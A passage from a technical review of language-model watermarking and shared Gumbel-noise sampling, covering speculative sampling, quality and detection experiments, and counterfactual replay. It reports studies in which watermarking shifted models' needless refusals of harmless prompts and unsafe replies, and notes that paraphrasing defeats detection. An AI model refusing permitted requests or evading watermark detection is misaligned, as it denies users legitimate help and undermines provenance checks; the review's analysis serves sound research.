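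F(x + y) + F(1 − x − y) = 1.

Comparing the two equations gives F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). Because F also never decreases and F(1) = 1, the only solution is F(x) = x, so the reweighting does nothing. With only two tokens, the first equation doesn't arise, and many other functions are possible.

The theorem rules out a scheme with no loss for any pair of models but doesn't give the size of the loss. In the example, keeping full strength reduces the acceptance rate of 0.90 by about 0.02. The theorem applies only to Hu and Huang's framework and its definition of full strength.

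### Keeping the strength or the speed

Hu and Huang propose two algorithms, one for each requirement. Both algorithms apply the same reweighting function and code to the two models, but they check the draft differently.

To preserve watermark strength, the software compares the draft and target models' keyed distributions when it decides whether to accept a token. The output then follows the target's keyed distribution exactly. Under Gumbel-delta, adding a draft model changes the speed but not the text.

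To keep the speed, the software takes the draft token from the keyed distribution but uses the original probabilities p and q to check it. In the example, it accepts 90% of draft tokens. The watermark's strength falls from 1.03 nats to 0.80 because ordinary randomness decides whether to accept a token and which token replaces a rejected one. When the draft model selects B, even someone who knows the key and both models' probabilities can't predict whether the software will write B or A.

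To remain unbiased, both algorithms record the context windows they have used. They must also record the window of a rejected token, because the replacement token is not independent of the rejected one.

Hu and Huang tested both algorithms on news summaries, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and a 68-million-parameter draft model. The table gives results for three draft tokens per step. Its last two columns show the average of −ln(p-value) per token for the maximin score, which uses the model's probabilities, and the U score, which doesn't.

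| Method | Tokens per step | Milliseconds per token | Maximin score | U score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, no draft | 1.00 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No watermark, with draft | 2.03 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel-delta, no draft | 1.00 | 30.4 | 1.71 | 0.376 |
| Gumbel-delta, keeping strength | 1.91 | 21.5 | 1.70 | 0.374 |
| Gumbel-delta, keeping speed | 2.02 | 20.2 | 0.33 | 0.094 |
| Gamma, no draft | 1.00 | 32.8 | 0.27 | 0.097 |
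| Gamma, keeping strength | 1.97 | 25.5 | 0.27 | 0.097 |
| Gamma, keeping speed | 2.03 | 24.0 | 0.02 | 0.028 |

Keeping the strength was clearly the better choice. It reduced tokens per step by about 6% for Gumbel-delta and 3% for Gamma, and generation was still much faster than without a draft model. Keeping the speed reduced Gumbel-delta's strength by about four fifths under the maximin score and three quarters under the U score. With the U score, reaching a p-value of one in a million would take about 147 tokens instead of 37.

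Longer drafts worsened the trade-off between strength and speed. When Gumbel-delta kept its strength, it lost 2.6% of its tokens per step with one draft token per step and 6.8% with four. When it kept its speed instead, its strength under the maximin score fell from 0.64 to 0.28 as the drafts lengthened. For Gamma, the U score did better than the maximin score at most draft lengths when speed was kept, probably because the maximin score tests for the target's keyed distribution, which the accepted draft tokens don't follow.

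The same pattern appeared with a larger target model of 13 billion parameters and in a test on open-ended text. Perplexity barely changed, as expected for unbiased methods. But the draft model was far smaller than its targets, and its proposals often failed. A provider with a better draft model would gain more speed, and its loss from watermarking could differ.

Hu and Huang also point out that if the provider keeps the watermark's strength, a user might notice the slightly slower generation and infer that the provider uses this algorithm, even though the user couldn't tell from the text.

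### Pseudorandom acceptance

He, Li and colleagues keep the full-speed requirement but drop the premise that the output must follow one designated keyed distribution. By their measure of strength, the average divergence, an unbiased watermark is as strong as possible whenever the key fully determines the token, even if the key would have selected a different token without a draft model.

This change also makes intermediate strengths measurable. He, Li and colleagues plot the greatest strength available at each acceptance rate for several families of samplers, using two invented distributions over ten tokens. Google's existing method, which Dathathri and colleagues described for SynthID-Text, achieves greater strength than Hu and Huang's because it also uses keyed randomness to choose the replacement for a rejected token. It still falls short of the maximum because it uses an ordinary random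 number to accept or reject the draft token.

He, Li and colleagues make that decision pseudorandom too. Their algorithm uses three independent sets of keyed numbers:

- The first selects the draft token from q, for example with the Gumbel-max trick.
- The second selects a replacement after a rejection, or the extra token after a fully accepted draft.
- The third supplies a number u between 0 and 1 for each draft token, and the software accepts the token if u < p(x)/q(x).

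In the example, if the draft model selects B, the software writes B when u is below 0.75 and A otherwise. Without the key, u looks uniform, so the acceptance rate is still 0.90 and the output still has the target's distribution. With the key and both models' probabilities, the token is certain, so the strength is back at 1.03 nats with no loss of speed.

This does not contradict the no-go theorem, because the algorithm does not meet the theorem's first requirement. Under a given key, it may output a different token than Gumbel-max sampling from p would.

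The difficulty is now in detection. The detector can recompute all three sets of numbers, but without the models it cannot determine whether a token came from the draft or from the second set. Each token therefore has two candidate values of U, and only the one that selected it carries the signal. When u is low, the software almost certainly accepted the draft token, so the detector uses the draft value if u is below a threshold and the other value otherwise. The threshold comes from a search on training texts. An earlier approach chose between the two values at random, in proportion to the average acceptance rate. For tournament sampling, a small neural network makes the choice.

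The tests paired Llama-7B with the 68-million-parameter draft model and Gemma-7B with Gemma-2B. With four draft tokens per step, Gumbel-max sampling produced as many tokens per step as sampling without a watermark, 2.10 for the Llama pair and 3.29 for the Gemma pair. For both watermarks, the new detectors caught more texts of a given length than the earlier approach. At 200 tokens, they came close to an ideal detector that always picks the right value.

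These comparisons used a false positive rate of 1%, far higher than a provider could accept when screening millions of texts. The baseline was the earlier way of choosing between the two values, and the tests did not include Hu and Huang's algorithm for preserving the watermark's strength. That algorithm leaves only one value of U per token and needs no trained threshold, but it produces a few percent fewer tokens per step. A provider whose detector has no access to the models might therefore prefer it.

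More tokens per step also don't guarantee faster generation. With Gumbel-max sampling on one set of questions, the Llama pair took 17.0 milliseconds per token with three draft tokens per step, compared with 22.1 without a draft model. The Gemma pair accepted far more draft tokens, but it took 28.9 milliseconds per token with four draft tokens per step, almost the same as the 29.2 without a draft model.

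## Controlled experiments on quality, behaviour and detection

In theory, an unbiased sampler leaves the average quality of a model's replies unchanged as long as every position gets new noise. In practice, noise can repeat because the provider keeps using the same key and the same context windows recur. Researchers therefore run a model on the same prompts with and without a watermark and compare the results.

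Such a test can only detect differences that are large for its sample size. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. The test would need about 17,000 questions for a one-point drop to equal two standard errors. Using the same questions in both runs reduces the error somewhat. The results apply only to the models and keys tested, and replies to different prompts under one key are not independent trials if they share context windows.

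### Summaries and translations

In an early test, Hu and colleagues had one small model summarise news articles and another translate English into Romanian. They tested Gamma reweighting and the inverse-transform version of delta-reweighting, but not Gumbel-delta. For the UWBench benchmark, Wu, Cui and colleagues compared more methods in a similar way, using 1,000 prompts with one reply to each. In the table, lower perplexity and higher BLEU are better.

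| Method | Perplexity, Hu et al. | BLEU, Hu et al. | Perplexity, UWBench | BLEU, UWBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 5.024 | 21.8 | 6.39 | 20.2 |
| Delta, inverse transform | 5.022 | 21.7 | – | – |
| Gamma | 5.019 | 21.8 | 6.49 | 20.6 |
| Tournament sampling | – | – | 6.37 | 20.4 |
| Gumbel-delta, key list | – | – | 6.19 | 20.5 |
| Inverse transform, key list | – | – | 6.58 | 18.0 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 5.313 | 21.0 | 6.85 | 19.9 |
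| Green list, δ = 2 | 6.253 | 19.5 | 8.37 | 17.9 |

Hu and colleagues report a margin of ±0.018 for most of their perplexities. If this is a standard error, their test could have detected a change of about 1%. The unbiased methods changed perplexity by at most 0.1%, while the stronger green list raised it by 24%. The translation test was much less precise, with a margin of ±0.3 BLEU, so even the weaker green list's loss of 0.8 BLEU is only about two standard errors.

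UWBench reports no margins of error, but the unbiased methods should differ only by chance, so the spread of their scores gives a rough estimate of the noise. Excluding the inverse-transform key list, their perplexities range from 6.19 to 6.53 and their BLEU scores from 20.1 to 20.7. A very weak green list (δ = 0.5) changes the distribution, but its perplexity of 6.52 and BLEU score of 20.6 fall within these ranges, so it could not be distinguished from an unbiased method on this test.

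The inverse-transform key list unexpectedly lost about as much BLEU as the strong green list, even though it is unbiased when averaged over keys. A likely reason is that the translations shared random numbers. UWBench's drift measurements, described earlier, suggest that its key lists may have started at the same entry for every reply. A thousand translations would then all use the same few dozen random numbers, and the benchmark would measure the effect of one list rather than the average over many. Repeating the test with many lists could settle this.

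### Benchmarks and human raters

Meta's TextSeal watermark uses Gumbel-max sampling with two keys. At each position it picks a key at random, choosing the second with probability α, normally 0.1, so the same prompt can get different replies. The detector computes Aaronson's score under both keys and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. According to Sander and colleagues' analysis, detection needs about 22% more text than with a single key at α = 0.1, and twice as much at α = 0.5. Replacing half of a single key's draws with ordinary random ones would require four times as much text as using that key throughout.

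Sander and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on twelve benchmarks. At a temperature of 0.6, its average accuracy was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

Code was the exception. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, a loss of six tasks each time. Sander and colleagues traced the extra failures to programs that used a type annotation such as "List" without importing it.

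They then repeated part of the test at the lower temperature with five different keys and, for comparison, five ordinary random seeds. Average accuracy on HumanEval was 97.6% with the watermark and 97.1% without, so the earlier drop was probably due to the particular key. The standard deviation was 2.4 points between keys and 0.9 points between seeds. When the software stopped watermarking context windows that had already occurred in the reply, the deviation between keys fell to 0.7 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the pattern was the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

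Other details of a benchmark's setup can affect accuracy far more than the watermark does. The unwatermarked model's accuracy on MMLU is 49.2% in the paper's main results and 87.6% in the repeat, although the stated sampling settings are the same. The method of extracting answers may have differed.

Sander and colleagues also paid raters to compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, written by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with and without the watermark. Three raters judged each pair. The majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unwatermarked one in 620. The remaining 4,737 pairs (79%) counted as ties.

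A result this close to even does not alone establish that the answers are equally good, because a small test would often miss a real difference. Sander and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than five percentage points, a margin they chose. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, well inside that margin. The results for each language also passed, except for Arabic, which narrowly failed. However, the ties include 706 pairs on which the three raters all disagreed, which is weaker evidence of equal quality than three raters seeing no difference. The answers were also short, at about 150 tokens.

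In the same experiment, the model wrote 16% more reasoning tokens with the watermark, 240 on average instead of 207. Sander and colleagues attribute this to sampling variation, but the increase occurred in all five languages, and they used the same secret key throughout. A test with several keys would show whether the increase comes from that particular key or from the watermarking method.

### Repetition loops

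Plain Gumbel-max sampling did have a clear drawback in another of Sander and colleagues' experiments. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems at temperature 1.0. They kept only complete solutions that had the right answer and did not repeat a passage over and over.

| Sampler | Share of solutions kept |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 48.0% |
| Tournament sampling | 48.2% |
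| TextSeal, two keys | 47.0% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 39.8% |

The shortfall for Gumbel-max is about eight standard errors, far too large to be explained by sampling error. Sander and colleagues attribute it to loops, in which a recurring phrase brings back the same noise and so tends to continue the same way. The context window was only three tokens long and the reasoning traces were long, so loops had many chances to form.

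The proof that Gumbel-max sampling is unbiased does not cover reused noise, and Sander and colleagues did not skip repeated windows in their main tests. The result is therefore evidence against using the plain sampler with short windows and no record of past windows.

### Truthfulness, safety and refusals

General benchmarks may miss changes in behaviour that depend on a few words, such as whether a model refuses a request. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested for such changes with a green-list watermark and a Gumbel watermark, mostly at temperature 1.0. They began with four open models of up to eight billion parameters and later added three with 14 to 27 billion.

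Another language model graded the truthfulness of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All four smaller models scored lower with either watermark, and the green list lowered scores more than the Gumbel watermark did. Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B's score fell substantially, while the other two stayed close to their original scores.

For safety, Verma and colleagues used 3,819 harmful prompts and counted unsafe replies. They also used 680 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and counted needless refusals. The direction of the changes depended on the model:

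- Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with the Gumbel watermark.
- Qwen2-7B refused fewer, by 7.0% and 9.1%, but gave more unsafe replies, by 1.2% and 3.9%.
- Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B hardly changed their refusal rates but gave more unsafe replies.

The refusal figures appear to be relative changes. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini needlessly refused about 100 of the 680 prompts, so a 43.5% increase would be about 43 more refusals, or six percentage points. That is still about three standard errors if the replies are independent.

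The Gumbel results are more surprising than the green list's, because the green list changes the model's distribution even on average. Verma and colleagues suggest that the Gumbel watermark limits the sampler's randomness and so alters the path each reply takes. But if the sampler is unbiased and the noise is new at every position, the expected number of refusals over all keys is the same as without a watermark. Any shift in the Gumbel results must therefore come from a breach of those conditions, the particular key or chance.

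### How an unbiased sampler can show a shift

A fixed key can produce a large shift because the first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. Every reply follows the same marker, which opens the model's turn. If the context window that seeds the noise covers only that marker, the first token gets the same noise for every prompt.

Suppose the first token begins either a refusal, with probability p, or an answer. Under the Gumbel-max trick, the software refuses if p is above a threshold that depends only on the noise. Over all keys, this threshold is uniform between 0 and 1, so each prompt gets a refusal with probability p. But under one key, all prompts have the same threshold.

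Suppose that 100 of the 680 harmless prompts have a refusal probability of 0.6, that 200 have a probability of 0.2, and that the model never refuses the rest. Ordinary sampling gives about 100 refusals, usually between 85 and 115. The keyed sampler gives 300 refusals under 20% of keys, 100 under 40% and none under the remaining 40%. The average over keys is still 100, but an experiment with one key could find a large change in either direction. Adding prompts would not help, because they would share the same threshold.

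Real replies have more than two possible openings, and a model can change course later, so the effect would normally be smaller. It would still fit the safety results, where the direction of the shift varied from model to model. To reveal the problem, the experimenter has to change the key, because the plain sampler would repeat its reply if asked the same question again under the same key.

The drop in truthfulness may also have come from a change in decoding. Verma and colleagues modified the Gumbel sampler to get varied replies. Their version works like GumbelSoft with its second temperature set to 1, so it is biased. They calculate that a token with probability 0.9 comes up only 81.6% of the time, so the alternative, with probability 0.1, becomes almost twice as common. The effect is like sampling at a higher temperature, so a drop in truthfulness would be unsurprising if the single-reply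 tests used this version. Such a bias would also be a better explanation than an unlucky key for why truthfulness fell in all four smaller models.

The remaining possibility is sampling error, since the prompt set was finite and each prompt got one reply. This could explain small changes, such as Qwen2-7B's 1.2% rise in unsafe replies under the green list, but probably not Phi-3-Mini's additional refusals under the Gumbel watermark.

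An experiment could separate these causes by using the exact Gumbel-max rule, skipping repeated windows, and running the whole test under many keys and equally many ordinary seeds. If the average shift disappears but the results vary more between keys than between seeds, the fixed key is responsible. Sander and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment, repeating tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge with five keys, but they did not cover safety or refusals.

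### Choosing among several replies

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy called Alignment Resampling, which generates several watermarked replies, scores them with a separate reward model trained on human preferences, and returns the one with the highest score. With two to four replies per prompt, the models' truthfulness and safety generally returned to or exceeded their original levels. A second reward model gave similar results, but choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity did not help consistently.

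The analysis assumes that reward scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The better of two independent replies then scores on average 0.56σ above the mean, and the best of four scores 1.03σ above it. With n replies, the gain grows roughly as the square root of ln n, so most of it comes from the first few replies.

These gains would occur without a watermark too. The experiments compare the best of several watermarked replies with a single unwatermarked one, so they show that selection can outweigh the shift, but not that it removes the cause. Selection also means that users no longer see an ordinary draw from the model's own distribution. Plain Gumbel-max sampling with one key always gives the same reply to a prompt, which leaves nothing to select from, so Verma and colleagues modified the sampler. TextSeal's two keys would provide some variety without biasing individual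 tokens.

Resampling had little effect on detection. For the Gumbel watermark on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the better of two replies raised the miss rate from 2.5% to 3.3%. But the false positive rate in that test was 5.9%, far too high for screening large numbers of texts.

### Detection with the model's probabilities

Hu and colleagues also measured how much evidence each token provided to a detector that knows the model's probabilities. In summaries, the average score per token was 0.88 for delta-reweighting and 0.22 for gamma-reweighting. In translations, the averages were 0.42 and 0.11.

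The gap follows from the two methods' average divergences, which set the expected score per token. Delta-reweighting's divergence equals the entropy, so the summaries had about 0.88 nats of entropy per token. Gamma-reweighting's divergence is much lower than delta-reweighting's when one token is very likely. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, delta-reweighting's divergence is about four times Gamma's, which is close to the ratio in both tasks.

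At a false positive rate of one in a million, the threshold for Hu and colleagues' score is 16.2. In summaries, the average total score would reach this threshold after about 18 tokens with delta-reweighting and 73 with gamma-reweighting. In translations, it would take about 39 and 153 tokens. Gumbel-delta is as strong as the inverse-transform version, so it should need about the same amount of text.

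### Detection without the model

UWBench tests detectors that have only the text and the key. Wu, Cui and colleagues generated texts of about 500 tokens with three open models of three to seven billion parameters, and set the detection thresholds from theory. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts each method's detector identified, averaged over models and datasets.

| Method | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
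|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 20 rounds | 99.0 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| MCmark, 10 segments | 98.5 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 94.0 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 87.1 | 79.0 | 68.6 |
| Gamma | 83.7 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| Gumbel-delta, key list | 77.4 | 72.4 | 67.1 |

Tournament sampling and MCmark matched the strong green list on detection without its loss of quality. Gumbel-delta's figure is low because searching through a list of keys weakens the test, so it does not apply to Aaronson's version.

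Detection also varied more between kinds of text than the averages show. Gamma's median p-value averaged 0.009, even though its detector caught two thirds of all texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so detection must have been very poor for some combinations of model and dataset.

None of these experiments compares context-window versions of Gumbel-delta, Gamma, tournament sampling and the green list on text of the same length and entropy. For simple distributions, the comparison can be made theoretically. The next table gives the approximate number of tokens a detector without access to the model needs to catch half of watermarked texts, at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. It assumes that every position has the same two possible tokens.

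| Method and score | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-delta, Aaronson's score | 80 | 280 |
| Gamma, U score | 50 | 1,200 |
| Tournament, 30 rounds, weighted score | 50 | 280 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 110 | 340 |

The tournament figures assume that the detector weights each round by its expected signal. With equal weights, the figures would be about 80 and 430, so the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of sampler. Gamma does well on a fair coin but needs four times as much text as Gumbel-delta when one token has probability 0.9. Many positions in language-model text are at least that predictable, which is consistent with Gamma's poor result in UWBench and the near tie between the tournament and the strong green list.

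### Gumbel-max against tournament sampling

Direct comparisons of these two methods disagree. Google's researchers found tournament sampling easier to detect, especially in low-entropy text. Sander and colleagues found the opposite when they used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write 400-token answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. At equal diversity of replies, TextSeal gave stronger evidence of a watermark than tournament sampling throughout the range they tested.

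However, the detectors did not use the same information. TextSeal's detector ran a second, smaller model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position and gave more weight to uncertain positions. This lowered TextSeal's median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·², and using the original 27-billion-parameter model instead lowered it to 10⁻⁸·². The tournament detector used a fixed weighted average over the tournament's rounds, without entropy estimates. Sander and colleagues varied the number of rounds from 2 to 20, whereas Google's main experiments used 30.

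Sander and colleagues also chose not to use Google's trained detector. They object that it does not guarantee a false positive rate and performed badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they could not reproduce its published results. The missing guarantee is a serious problem for a provider that may accuse someone of using AI. But a comparison that leaves out one method's best detector cannot establish which sampler produces the stronger signal.

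The mathematics solutions allow a comparison without entropy weighting. The median p-value was about 10⁻⁹ for plain Gumbel-max and 10⁻¹² for tournament sampling. The Gumbel-max solutions averaged about 2,400 tokens, compared with 3,300 to 3,500 for the other samplers, because the filter had removed long, repetitive solutions. The medians are about equal after adjusting for length. Sander and colleagues also cite a large 2025 comparison in which Gumbel-max had the best balance of detection and quality, ahead of tournament sampling, DiPmark and the green list. Several researchers worked on both studies.

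Detection also varied widely by language. In the experiment with human raters, TextSeal's detector caught 63% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It caught 83% of Arabic texts and 80% of Chinese texts, but only 54% of English and 51% of Japanese. Sander and colleagues think differences in entropy are the likely cause. To check for false alarms, they ran the detector on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured false positive rate stayed close to the intended one down to about 1 in 10,000, but the sample is too small to measure much rarer errors precisely.

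The signal can carry over to a model trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on the mathematics solutions and tested its preferred next tokens with the watermark's key. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 10⁻¹⁴ for tournament sampling. Gumbel-max also gave the strongest signal when they used the same amount of training text for each method.

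### Edited and diluted text

Editing weakens all context-window watermarks because each changed token spoils its own score and the scores of the next few positions. With a window of two tokens, each score depends on the current token and the two before it. Replacing a random 10% of the tokens leaves all three unchanged at about 73% of positions, so the excess score also falls to about 73% of its original value. Longer windows cause a larger drop. Thorough paraphrasing leaves few runs of words intact. In UWBench, it reduced detection at a 1% false positive rate to about 5% or less for every method whose noise depends on context or position.

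UWBench's results for random replacement are harder to explain. Replacing 10% of tokens reduced detection at the same false positive rate from 97% to 92% for the strong green list, but from 97% to 26% for tournament sampling. The two methods had similar p-values before editing and, according to the paper, used windows of the same length, so they should have lost a similar share of their signal. A difference in the implementations, such as a longer window for tournament sampling, may explain the gap.

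Adding human writing to a watermarked text doesn't change the scores of the original tokens, but it adds noise to the total. Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. Once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, a test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01.

Their alternative is to search for the watermarked part. The detector tests overlapping windows of doubling lengths, then corrects the p-value for the number of windows tested. This kept the p-value below 10⁻⁴ even in a 12,000-token document. In an 8,000-token document, the search still worked when the watermarked text was in three separate pieces. With five pieces of about 80 tokens each, performance dropped because each piece contained too little evidence to offset the correction.

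## Experiments that share noise between models

The noise in Gumbel-max sampling does not depend on the model's probabilities, so researchers can use the same noise to sample from two different models, or from one model before and after a change. These experiments need no secret key, and the noise usually comes from an ordinary random seed.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions with ordinary sampling, part of the difference between their scores is luck. Even two copies of one model would get different questions wrong. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this luck by giving both models the same Gumbel noise at every position. Two identical copies then write identical replies, and the measured difference is exactly zero. Each model's replies still follow its own distribution,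 so the expected difference between two models' scores stays the same. Only its variance changes:

variance with shared noise = variance with separate noise − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is that of the two models' scores under shared noise. It is positive if the models tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model is right with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6. Each reply scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between the models' scores is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. With shared noise, the weaker model is right only when the stronger one is also right, so the difference is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and its variance is 0.09. Sharing noise therefore gives the same precision with a fifth as many replies to this question. It does not reduce the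 uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance always falls when there are two possible one-token answers and both models give each a nonzero probability. With more possible one-token answers, they prove it only for models whose probabilities are close enough. This fits the earlier result on speculative sampling that two models with similar probabilities usually select the same token under shared noise.

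The experiments covered three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, three compressed versions of the largest, and several models from the Mistral and Qwen families. On computer science questions from MMLU, comparing the two smallest Llama models to a given accuracy took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. For some more closely related pairs, the reduction reached 75%. Similar pairs, such as the eight-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version, also needed fewer samples on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval. Shared noise did not reduce the number of samples for other pairs, because their scores were not positively correlated. The method is therefore more useful for a developer comparing successive versions of one model than for a public ranking of unrelated models.

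Sharing noise takes no extra computation. PyTorch's standard sampler already uses the Gumbel-max trick, so the experimenter only has to run both models with the same seed. The models need a common vocabulary because each noise value belongs to a particular token.

The noise should also be new for every question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a Qwen model answered a whole set of multiple-choice questions with one seed, and noise that favoured B on one question favoured it on all the others. Across repeated runs, the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied 11.8 times as much as they did after shuffling each question's answers between runs. With separate noise for each question, the ratio was 1.03. A fixed watermark key can distort a refusal test in the same way.

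### Rankings that change

Many chatbot rankings are based on pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Unlike an average score, the win rate depends on whether the models share noise.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions, each with one good and one bad answer. The table shows each model's probability of giving the good answer and its average win rate against the other two.

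| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 comes last with separate noise and first with shared noise. On question 1, models 2 and 3 are almost equally good, but with separate noise model 3 wins 26% of the time and loses 24%. Most of these wins are luck, and shared noise turns the lucky wins into ties. Lucky wins are most common on questions where the models are right about half the time.

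Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that an apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. In this example, however, the treatment of ties matters as much as the noise. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank the models by their average probability of a good answer, with model 1 first. With more than two levels of quality, the two methods could still disagree under that rule.

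In one experiment, six Llama models answered 500 questions from chatbot users with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Sharing noise between the eight-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version produced 24% more ties than using separate noise. With separate noise, the two models' win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% were statistically indistinguishable. With shared noise, the win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model alone ranked first. The order of the six models did not otherwise change.

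### Skipping scores that cancel

If a human or a paid model scores each reply, identical replies from two models can also save money. Their scores cancel from the difference between the models, so they don't need scoring. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, work out which scores a comparison needs before buying any.

Their main sampler applies the acceptance rule of speculative sampling to complete replies, rather than sharing Gumbel noise token by token. A base model drafts each reply, and the sampler either keeps it as the updated model's reply or draws a replacement. This makes the two models give the same reply as often as possible.

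Storing scores avoids scoring repeated replies again. Skipping scores that cancel out in the average difference removed 56% of the remaining scoring for versions of a small Qwen model and 90% for versions of SmolLM2. With the main sampler, the scores needed for the average difference are normally enough to calculate its variance too. Other samplers can require extra scores for the variance. For example, if one draw gives replies X and Y and the next gives Y and X, the average difference is zero whatever the scores are, but the variance still depends on them.

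### Replaying a reply after a change

A counterfactual describes what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same. For a language model, this means changing a word, the prompt or the model itself and regenerating the reply with the same noise.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, record the state of the random number generator at every position. After an edit, the software restores these states one by one, which recreates the noise without storing a value for every token in the vocabulary. Restarting from the original seed would not work, because generation resumes partway through the reply and the first regenerated token would get the noise from the start of the reply.

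Gumbel noise suits this purpose because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can make another token replace the original one only if it raises the ratio of that token's probability to the original's. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the software wrote A. The noise for A minus the noise for B must then have been above ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay gives A whenever the difference is above −0.85, so it is certain to give A again. If the edit instead makes the tokens equally likely, the difference must be above 0 to give A, and the replay switches to B one time in six.

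Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words with new noise, but with the original noise the next sentence was identical and the plot diverged only later, ending happily instead of sadly. They then changed one token in each of 4,000 replies from two eight-billion-parameter models. At every temperature they tried, the regenerated text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with new noise. This also held with truncation, which can break the stability guarantee.

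They also used replay to look for bias. The models invented census records, and the software changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries. In the Llama model's 114 records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. In the original records, the median income was the same for both sexes.

### Recovering noise from a text

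Often nobody recorded the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text and the model's probabilities, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each position, the software does the following:

1. It draws a winning score from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is the same whichever token won.
2. It draws a score for every other token from that token's own distribution, restricted to values below the winning score.
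3. It subtracts the logarithm of each token's probability from its score, which leaves the noise.

In the running example, token B has probability 0.3. If the text contains B and the winning score is 0.50, then B's noise is 0.50 − ln 0.3, or 1.70. Another run would give different noise that also selects B, so one text has many possible counterfactuals.

Ravfogel and colleagues used shared noise to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed GPT2-XL's stored location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They had the original model continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise and replayed it in the edited model. The typical edit distance between the two models' outputs was 10–15%, although such a narrow edit should have left the text almost unchanged. Other techniques, such as steering a model's internal activity or training it to follow instructions, changed the text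 more. Edit distance can exaggerate a small effect, because one different token changes the context for all later ones.

They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model moved it to Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. For example, a founding date of 1308 became 1108.

The 45.4% that still mention Paris do not directly measure how often the edit fails. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replay always raises the probability of the token in the original text. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only options, and the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.3. New noise would give "Paris" 30% of the time, but noise inferred from a sentence that says "Paris" would give it 60% of the time. The bias is small if the original model was almost certain of "Paris".

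### Rewriting students' work

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the method to human-written text. An exemplary essay may differ so much from a student's own work that the student cannot learn much from it. They therefore generate a version of the student's text that would earn a different score but stays close to the original.

Their software infers noise as if a language model had written the student's text. It then changes the target score in the prompt and generates new text by reusing the noise, multiplied by β. A larger β keeps the new text closer to the student's. The output is not an exact counterfactual, because the inference step is a simplified version of hindsight sampling and scaling the noise changes the distribution.

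They also trained the model, first to imitate student writing and then to prefer examples with the requested score. The table shows the separate effects of the training and the noise for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Similarity is one minus the ratio of edit distance to text length. Validity measures agreement between the requested score and an automatic grader's score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

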